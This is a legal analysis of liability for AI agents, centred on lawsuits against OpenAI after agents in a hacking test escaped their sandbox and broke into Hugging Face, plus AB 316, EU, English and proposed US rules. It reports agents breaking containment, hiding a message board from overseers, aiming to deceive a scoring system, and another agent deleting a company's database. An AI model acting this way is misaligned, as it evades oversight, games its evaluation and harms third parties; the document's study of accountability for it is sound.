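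Bonta relies on the unfair competition law, which doesn't require the state to show any loss of its own, and on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. He argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who uses a connected computer. He wants changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

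Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also objects that he has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That objection could backfire, because OpenAI would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable if every laboratory had identified the problem before July. Showing that competitors take the same risks is not a complete defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them.

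By mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law.

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official confirmed on 30 September (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't be why it started, though it may have widened it. The commission doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so it could focus on whether OpenAI's public descriptions of its safeguards were true.

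### Whose intent counts

LASST's claim is harder to prove than Bonta's because it depends on a computer-crime law. Even the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provisions on careless damage require intentional access. The main provisions of California's act require the defendant to have acted "knowingly", and some also cover a person who causes the access. The claim requires at least that OpenAI knew its agents were getting into somebody else's computers, though not that it knew the access was illegal.

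The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's Comet suggests that OpenAI, as the agents' only user, was the one who accessed Hugging Face. However, that reasoning doesn't establish that OpenAI intended the access. OpenAI did intend its agents to hack the targets inside the sandbox, but nobody has produced an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had hired 700 people to take the same test and they had broken into Hugging Face to improve their scores, they would have known what they were doing and could have gone to prison. Hugging Face could also have argued that OpenAI was responsible for what its employees did in the course of their jobs. When software does the same thing, there is no employee whose intent a court could attribute to the company. The agents wrote plenty about their plans, and some of it was openly about deceiving the scoring software. That text may show what OpenAI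 could have discovered by reading it, but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That doesn't help OpenAI much, because a company that had deliberately sent a cautious agent into Hugging Face's computers would still have accessed them intentionally.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

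LASST says that before the attack, OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The timeline supports part of this. In late May, an OpenAI team knew some agents had reached the internet against the rules. By 27 June, responders knew agents were using the package service as a message board and a way through the network. By 5 July, staff knew agents had taken over the service.

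However, reaching the internet is different from breaking into a company's servers, and the package service belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July also suggests that the people handling the matter didn't yet know where the attack had come from. Based on the public record, OpenAI knew that its agents might attack an outside system but probably didn't know that they were doing so. Internal messages could change this conclusion, and LASST may obtain some if its lawsuit lasts long enough.

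LASST could try to combine what different employees knew. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise in early July that the message board existed, even though responders had found it on 27 June. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add up the knowledge of a bank's employees, so that the bank couldn't avoid liability by dividing the facts among them. But the combined facts must still amount to the required knowledge, and OpenAI's staff aren't known to have noticed an attack on Hugging Face before 11 July.

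Courts can also treat a person as knowing something if he believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. This rule doesn't fit well either, because OpenAI investigated both alerts and on 5 July shut down the service it knew was compromised. Its investigation may have been poor without being a deliberate attempt to stay ignorant.

What OpenAI learned on 20 July affects how a court should judge later incidents, but it can't make an attack that ended on 13 July intentional. According to Bonta's complaint, another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If someone read the alert and let the run continue, it would be much easier to argue that OpenAI knew what was happening. If nobody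 read it, OpenAI would have to explain why, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, an escape didn't stop the run automatically.

An automatic stop would be good engineering, but laws that base liability on what a company knew give it a weaker reason to invest in monitoring, since a company that watches its agents closely will know more about what they do wrong. Negligence law has less of this problem, because failing to watch can itself be careless.

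### Negligence

The warnings matter much more in a negligence claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of signs the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July may matter more than its decision to let the run continue on 27 June, even though the earlier decision looks bad. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents under test had used a previously unknown flaw to take over the package service. It responded by blocking the vulnerable parts, removing a shared credential from new runs and telling the service's supplier. Two days after testing resumed, agents got past the remaining controls through another previously unknown flaw in the same service.

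Negligence law doesn't require a defendant to foresee the exact route by which harm occurs, so OpenAI might have been negligent even though it couldn't have repaired a flaw that nobody had found. Models that had found one unknown flaw in a service could be expected to find another, especially in a test of their ability to find flaws. OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off until it had replaced the service, and the main drawback would have been a delay. It removed the service from the research environment after 20 July, but courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, because that would discourage repairs.

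Hugging Face would also have to show that more care would have prevented the attack. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, because OpenAI could have started another with the same model. The May warning might matter more for causation. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new message board on 8 July ran on a model it had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Responding to the warning in May might therefore have produced a model less inclined to look for a way out.

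OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, because the agents exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. California courts can reduce compensation by the claimant's share of the fault. The argument would probably lower an award but not eliminate it, since Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from a customer's test.

The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle, because a court might treat Hugging Face's costs, presumably staff time, outside investigators and rebuilt servers, as purely financial losses. Hugging Face might get around this by arguing that the agents damaged its property, but without a lawsuit from Hugging Face, no court will decide the point. The owners of the exposed credentials have little loss to claim, and any penalties California wins will go to public funds. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill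 to extend liability for AI.

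## Two statutes on responsibility for software: California's AB 316 and the EU product liability directive

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and Railway's chief executive called the program that deleted PocketOS's database a "rogue customer AI". Two recent laws limit how far such explanations can protect a company. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The European Union's new product liability directive makes the manufacturer of defective software liable without proof of carelessness, but only for some kinds of loss. Neither law would have much helped PocketOS or the shop that refunded the wrong item.

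### The excuse that AB 316 removes

AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added one short section to California's Civil Code. The section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law's definition of AI covers chatbots and agents because it includes systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

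The bill's first version, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), covered only defendants who had developed or used the AI. Legislators then added "modified", which made it harder for a company that retrains someone else's model to avoid coverage by claiming that it neither developed nor used the AI. The final wording covers the model developer, the agent vendor, the deployer and usually the user.

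AB 316 doesn't cover a company whose systems the agent merely acted on. If PocketOS sued Railway, Railway could still argue that a customer's agent had deleted the database by itself, because Railway hadn't developed, modified or used that agent. PocketOS would presumably reply that its complaint was about Railway's API, which deleted the volume without any delay.

Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose the shop's agent emails a home address to a stranger, who then burgles the house, and the resident sues the shop. The shop can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to send the email, but it can still argue that the burglar already had the address, that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, or that the vendor's harness failed to enforce the shop's list of permitted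 recipients.

The second of those arguments is close to the one the law forbids. "Nobody could have predicted what the model did" is evidence about foreseeability, but it also suggests that the model acted autonomously. Defence lawyers will probably present it as evidence about foreseeability, and courts will have to decide how much of it to allow. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

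AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue. The Senate's analysis, California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), points out that Californians were already responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff still has to prove carelessness, a broken contract, a defective product or some other ground. The shop could therefore win a negligence case if it had tested its agent properly and set sensible limits. Similarly, the non-profit LASST still has to prove knowledge in its computer-crime claim against OpenAI, despite AB 316.

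AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, a defense that would probably have failed in most cases anyway. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's version of it, and American agency law already treats a program as its user's instrument. The statute should help plaintiffs most when a defendant compares the model's choice to a stranger's unexpected crime, which can sometimes break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm.

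The Assembly's final vote on AB 316 was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Maggy Krell, linked it to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", as quoted in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). One such case had already raised the question of whether an AI application is a product.

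### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversing with simulated people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Several of her claims relied on product liability, and the defendants replied that the app was a service.

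In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue. Judge Anne Conway noted that American courts generally don't treat words, ideas or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She drew on a 2022 case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who hit the plaintiff. The Florida trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned the app's design, not the ideas in it.

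Conway applied the same distinction. Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' programmed human mannerisms, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within the app.

The distinction is hard to apply to a language model. Conway accepted that the conversations may have harmed Setzer, but reasoned that the design defects had made them possible. A lawyer could make the same argument about almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot. The distinction is easier to apply to agents that take actions, because a harness that lets a model delete files without a check has a design problem regardless of what the model wrote beforehand.

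She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology and had supplied computing power without which the product would not have existed. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough on its own. A developer that supplies the model inside another company's agent could face a similar claim.

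The ruling carries limited weight because it came before any trial, and Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She also left open whether the chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment, which could give later defendants a strong argument. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others, so no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

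### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines "product" to include software, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive replaces one from 1985, written with physical goods in mind.

Under the directive, information is still not a product. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its manufacturer would call the advice information, and the injured user would blame the software that generated it. The directive leaves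 unclear who would be right.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. An older agent could come under the new rules if its vendor substantially modifies it, perhaps by replacing the model. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

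Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have given people who had to prove fault access to evidence about high-risk systems, and it would sometimes have let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants whose losses fall outside the product liability directive therefore depend on each country's rules about fault and contract.

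### Defects, components and updates

Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. An agent that keeps buying the wrong kettle is probably not defective in this sense, because the mistake doesn't make it unsafe. A court has to consider foreseeable misuse, the other products that customers will connect, the product's ability to learn after release, and its cybersecurity. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so warnings like those that helped the Hangzhou company avoid liability in China would be less useful under the directive.

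The European Parliament and Council also write in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive goes further than AB 316 because the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which programmers have discussed publicly since 2022.

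A language model inside an agent would probably count as a component. If a defective model makes the agent defective, the claimant can recover the full amount from either the agent vendor or the model developer, and the two can dispute their shares. The model developer has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design or in the vendor's instructions. In a case like PocketOS's, a developer might argue that the harness should have blocked the deletion. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative.

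Manufacturers of traditional goods can usually avoid liability for defects that arise after they release the product, but this defence doesn't cover defects in software, updates or connected services that the manufacturer still controls, or a failure to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. If a vendor switches its home assistant to a new model that then starts deleting family photographs, the vendor can't defend itself by showing that the old model was harmless. A court could reduce the award if the vendor had released a fix and the family had carelessly failed to install it.

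The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price can make the supply commercial, as can collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product takes on liability for the software's defects.

The exemption could leave a gap for agents, because users can add tools themselves. If a user installs a volunteer's free file-management tool and her agent uses it to erase her photographs, the volunteer is exempt. The vendor isn't responsible for the tool merely because its harness allowed the connection. The user would have to show that the agent itself was defective, perhaps because it ran deletions from unknown tools without asking her. That argument is plausible because courts must consider the foreseeable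 effects of other products.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the vendor holds the records. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a vendor might have to explain its logs. Defendants can ask for evidence too.

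The directive also tells courts when to presume part of the claim. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
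| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption should matter most for agents. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works to show that proof is too difficult. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The family with the missing photographs could use the record of commands to show that the agent deleted them after it was asked to sort them. The vendor might respond with evidence that someone in the family had asked the agent to delete them.

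### Which losses count

The directive's presumptions help only people whose losses it covers. Only natural persons (human beings) can claim for their losses. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. Victims can also recover financial losses that result from one of these harms, such as wages lost after an injury.

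The directive restricts claims involving professional use more tightly for data than for property. Someone who uses a laptop for both family and business can claim if an agent damages it, but she can't claim if the agent deletes a file she uses for both. According to the preamble, the drafters wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. That may be sensible for the courts, but programming agents mostly handle professional data, so the exclusion leaves much of the harm they are likely to cause outside the directive.

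Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive, though victims may have claims under other laws. The table applies these rules to some of the earlier examples, assuming that a defect caused each loss.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| An agent turns off a family's heating and the pipes burst | Yes, for damage to the home | Negligence |
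| The same happens in a company's office | No, because the victim is a company | Contract or negligence |
| An agent deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, for any material loss, including recovery costs | Contract with the vendor |
| An agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No | Contract with the software supplier |
| An agent refunds $89 instead of $38 | No | Asking the customer to return the money, or contract with the vendor |
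| An agent emails a friend's address to a stranger | No | Data protection law |

The directive wouldn't help the law firm in the EchoLeak example either. A security flaw can make software defective, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the directive covers confidential files only if they are destroyed or corrupted, not if they are stolen.

### The wrong refund and PocketOS

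The shop's $51 loss is purely financial, so the directive gives it no claim, even if the agent was defective. In California, AB 316 would prevent the vendor from blaming the model's autonomy. But the shop would first need a valid claim against the vendor, and its best one would be breach of contract. A customer who was wrongly denied a refund wouldn't need AB 316, because she could rely on the terms of sale.

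PocketOS had much more at stake. The deletion happened before the new directive applied, but a claim for a similar loss in Europe in 2027 would still fail, because PocketOS is a company and its database held business data. Even a sole trader who rented out three cars couldn't claim for lost bookings, because she would have used the data professionally. Railway also recovered the data, which would weaken a claim further, since data that the victim gets back at no cost doesn't automatically count as a material loss.

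Suppose instead that California law applied and PocketOS sued Cursor and Anthropic. Neither company could argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but both could point to the broad token in an unrelated file, the missing independent backup and Railway's immediate deletion.

They could also object that PocketOS had suffered only financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost because of a gas leak, since it hadn't injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. PocketOS would reply that its database was property. But in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeal court held that a lost database was not a "direct physical loss" when the equipment that stored it was unharmed. That case was about an insurance policy, so it is only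 a rough guide to negligence or product liability.

AB 316 would also add little to any contract claim that PocketOS's customers brought against PocketOS.

### England's answer without a new statute

England has neither an equivalent of AB 316 nor the new EU rules. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how existing law deals with harm that nobody intended. They wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology and published the statement on 7 July 2026. It isn't law, though courts have cited the taskforce's earlier work.

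The UKJT's main conclusion is that English law can resolve most AI disputes without special legislation. An AI system can't itself be liable. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the rule making employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing doesn't extend to AI, though an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

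A victim therefore usually needs a contract or proof of somebody's carelessness. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT statement identifies contract as the main basis of liability and accepts that the victim bears the loss if nobody is at fault. A victim in California can also be left with the loss, because AB 316 removes a defense without making anyone strictly liable.

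Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that a company can't avoid responsibility for giving customers false information simply because a chatbot produced it. Moffatt might well have won in England. But the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable harm from other people's use of it. In England, too, PocketOS would probably have to rely on its contracts.

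English law differs from the new directive most on strict liability. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* implemented the older European directive and defines a product as goods or electricity. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the act covers AI built into a physical product, but probably not software supplied on its own. A family whose pipes burst because of a faulty thermostat with built-in AI could claim from the thermostat's manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the family had downloaded the same software to control an ordinary thermostat, it would probably have to prove that somebody had been careless. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the government, is reviewing the act, so this difference may not last.

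## A US bill to extend liability and supplier contracts that shift it

AB 316 stops a company from blaming its software, but American computer-crime law still requires proof of intent. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a federal bill that would relax this requirement in cases against companies that build or run agents. At least one large AI supplier has updated its contracts to make business customers responsible for its AI's mistakes. The bill concerns what companies owe to victims, while the contracts divide responsibility between supplier and customer, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

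### What the bill would change

To convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said of attacks like the one on Hugging Face that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

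The new bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would cover developers and operators (those who run agents). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, parts of the existing act would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and it failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

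In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. That definition is hard to apply to a program, so courts would presumably examine what the operator knew. Hawley seems to intend this, since he wrote in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

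Where the existing act requires intentional access, the bill appears to require knowingly running the agent. That would have made a large difference to any case over Hugging Face. OpenAI knew it was running agents, so prosecutors could have concentrated on whether it ignored a serious risk when it resumed testing on 7 July. As a developer, OpenAI could hardly have denied having reason to know that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, and the dispute would have been about its safeguards instead.

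A company might not know that it is an operator. Dickinson Wright points out that employees sometimes start agents without telling their legal or IT departments. The company could argue that it hadn't knowingly run the agent, and prosecutors would reply that the employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. California's attorney general, who currently relies on state law against OpenAI, could then use federal hacking law directly.

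The present act lets some victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, but it expressly bars claims for the negligent design of software. A developer that left out reasonable safeguards would probably cite that exclusion, so the bill will need to override it to help victims.

The bill would do little about the other accidents in this report. PocketOS's agent used the company's own token to delete data in the company's own account, which a court might not consider hacking. The shop's wrong refund also went through an account the agent was allowed to use. The bill better fits the case of the man whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system, but prosecutors would have to show that he consciously ignored the risk of a break-in when he asked for a place in the class.

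### Penalties and status

Under the existing act, someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it can face up to five years in prison for a first offence if the losses reach $5,000. Hawley wants higher criminal penalties. Murphy says the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

Courts can't imprison a company, so to send an executive to prison, prosecutors would need a case against that executive personally. American law occasionally makes this easy. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he'd had the authority to prevent it. But that case arose under food safety law, which doesn't require intent, and the president was only fined. If the AI bill requires proof of what each executive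 knew, few are likely to go to prison.

The coverage doesn't make clear whether the bill has been formally introduced in the Senate. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says "announced", while MeriTalk's headline says the senators introduced it. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, lapses and must be reintroduced. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, expressed doubt that it would advance so late in the session. President Trump has also repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party.

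### Should running a known risk be a crime?

Hawley mainly argues that AI companies will take more care over training if they have to pay for what their agents do. He also objects to executives who warn that their products may escape control while avoiding responsibility for the damage. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made a related point about the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, saying that companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

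Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks companies already know enough to be guilty. He argues that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could claim ignorance, and that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing". But this is closer to recklessness. A hospital knows that its surgeons sometimes make mistakes, and that doesn't mean it knowingly injures the next patient. Kajunju's argument therefore supports changing the statute more than prosecuting companies under the current one.

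Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent solely because its agent broke the law. This is a good objection to a law that equates the agent's act with the company's intention, but a weaker one to the bill as MeriTalk describes it. Under that bill, an operator would have to know it was running the agent and, on the natural reading, have been reckless about the danger. The same speakers acknowledged that some criminal statutes already allow liability for recklessness.

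The objection applies better to developers. "Had reason to know" combined with a failure to take reasonable precautions is close to ordinary negligence, and criminal law usually requires more than that for a prison sentence. Hawley has described more than one standard. His article proposed liability for reckless design, but at the hearing he compared AI companies with makers of faulty products, who can be liable even if they weren't careless. If an agent escaped from a well-designed sandbox, its developer could be liable under strict product liability but probably not under the bill.

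Much would therefore depend on which safeguards are reasonable. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents act too quickly and too often for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A jury might have to decide how many dangerous actions an automated reviewer can miss and still count as a reasonable safeguard. MeriTalk mentions no safe harbour, meaning a set of precautions that would protect a company from liability. With one, companies would know in advance what to do, but they could also remain protected long after their agents had learned to get around the listed precautions.

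RedState compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer liable when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison works if a criminal directs an agent to hack a bank, but not for OpenAI's test, in which the company ran the agents itself. RedState also argues that heavy liability would slow American companies competing with China, a concern Republican senators also raised at the hearing. That concern is serious if liability makes companies abandon useful work, but it is harder to accept as a reason for Hugging Face to pay for cleaning up after OpenAI's test.

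Even if Congress changed the law, Bailey isn't sure it would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral. A special rule for AI agents would invite arguments about whether a program counts as one. It could also treat a company more harshly for reckless use of an agent than for reckless use of a conventional program that did the same damage. Congress could avoid these problems by applying the rule to any software whose operator knows it may break into other computers.

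### What "solely responsible" means

Dickinson Wright contrasts the bill with the updated Commercial Terms of a provider it calls one of the biggest builders of agents. Those terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake.

A supplier can limit what it owes a customer in several ways. A disclaimer removes a promise, for example that the software will be accurate. A liability cap sets the most the customer can recover, and commercial software contracts often tie it to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims, and either the supplier or the customer can give one. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2023 that they would defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their AI's output. Those promises don't cover a shop whose agent has emailed a customer's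 address to a stranger.

Suppliers have some good reasons for these terms. The shop chooses its agent's tools and credentials, and the supplier may not know whether the agent is answering questions about kettles or transferring money. A supplier that charges $100 a month can't sensibly insure every possible use. But the shop can't inspect or retrain the model, and the supplier may change it without the shop noticing. A bank may be able to negotiate the terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard ones or find another supplier.

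Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. In 2025 California's supreme court held that a contract can't cap damages for deliberate injury, though caps on ordinary breaches of contract can still stand. Most of agents' mistakes won't look like deliberate injury by the supplier, so the exception will seldom help the shop.

### A $200,000 claim

Suppose the shop's agent, while trying to find a missing parcel, gets into the computers of a courier that the shop has never dealt with and causes a day's outage. The courier sues the shop and wins $200,000. The shop claims against the agent vendor, whose contract caps recovery at $20,000. If the shop proves that the vendor broke the contract, it gets $20,000 back and pays the remaining $180,000 itself.

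The $20,000 is only a maximum. If the contract makes the shop solely responsible and the vendor has broken no other promise, the shop may recover nothing.

The courier didn't sign this contract, so the cap doesn't limit what it can claim. It could sue the vendor directly if it had a legal ground such as negligence. But the contract can still determine who pays in the end, as the table shows. Each row assumes that the shop or the vendor owes the courier the full $200,000.

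| What happens | Vendor's final cost | Shop's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| The courier recovers from the shop, which recovers the capped amount from the vendor | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| The courier recovers from the shop, which has no claim against the vendor | $0 | $200,000 |
| The courier recovers from the vendor, which has no claim against the shop | $200,000 | $0 |
| The courier recovers from the vendor, and the shop has promised to indemnify the vendor in full | $0 | $200,000 |
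| The same, but the shop has only $50,000 left | $150,000 | $50,000 |

As the last row shows, a vendor can't rely entirely on its contract, because an indemnity from a bankrupt customer is worth very little. The customer's bankruptcy is also why the courier benefits from being able to sue the vendor directly. If it could sue only the shop, it would recover just $50,000 of its loss.

The AI Agent Accountability Act would make it easier for the courier to hold the vendor or the model developer liable. The companies could presumably still divide the compensation by contract, but they couldn't transfer an executive's prison sentence to someone at another company.

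Congress could also restrict the contracts. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a broader bill from Democrat Dick Durbin, would create liability for both developers and deployers. Its second title is headed "Unconscionable liability limitations". A contract term is unconscionable if it is so unfair that a court refuses to enforce it. If a court struck out the $20,000 cap, the shop could claim its full loss from the vendor but would still have to show that the vendor was responsible.

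### Mobley v. Workday

Someone outside the contract can sue a supplier, as a case about hiring software shows. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived shortly before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023, although it had never considered employing him.

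Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court for northern California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent in this legal sense, because employers had allegedly handed over part of their hiring decisions to it. She distinguished Workday's software from ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and email, which don't choose candidates.

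Mobley's claim is compatible with the rule that a program can't be a legal agent, because the claim treats Workday, the company, as the agent. Workday allegedly used the software to screen applicants for employers. A company that sold Luna to other shopkeepers could face a similar claim from applicants Luna turned down.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that it did. Its contracts with employers couldn't stop Mobley from suing, because he never agreed to them. The contracts could still matter if Workday loses and asks the employers to share the cost.

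Mobley could rely on statutes that specifically cover agents, but the courier would probably have to rely on negligence law, which limits recovery for purely financial losses.

### Insurance

The shop could try to insure the $180,000 that its contract leaves it to pay, but its existing policy may not help. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, along with a few other harms such as defamation. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has also published exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to policies from January 2026. The broadest one lets an insurer refuse even a property damage claim, such as one for burst pipes, if generative AI caused the damage.

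Other insurers have begun to sell specialised cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, for legal claims that arise when a company's AI performs worse than expected. If Armilla expected the refund agent to get 1% of its cases wrong, a single wrong refund might fall within that 1%. A rise to 10% would be a much stronger basis for a claim.

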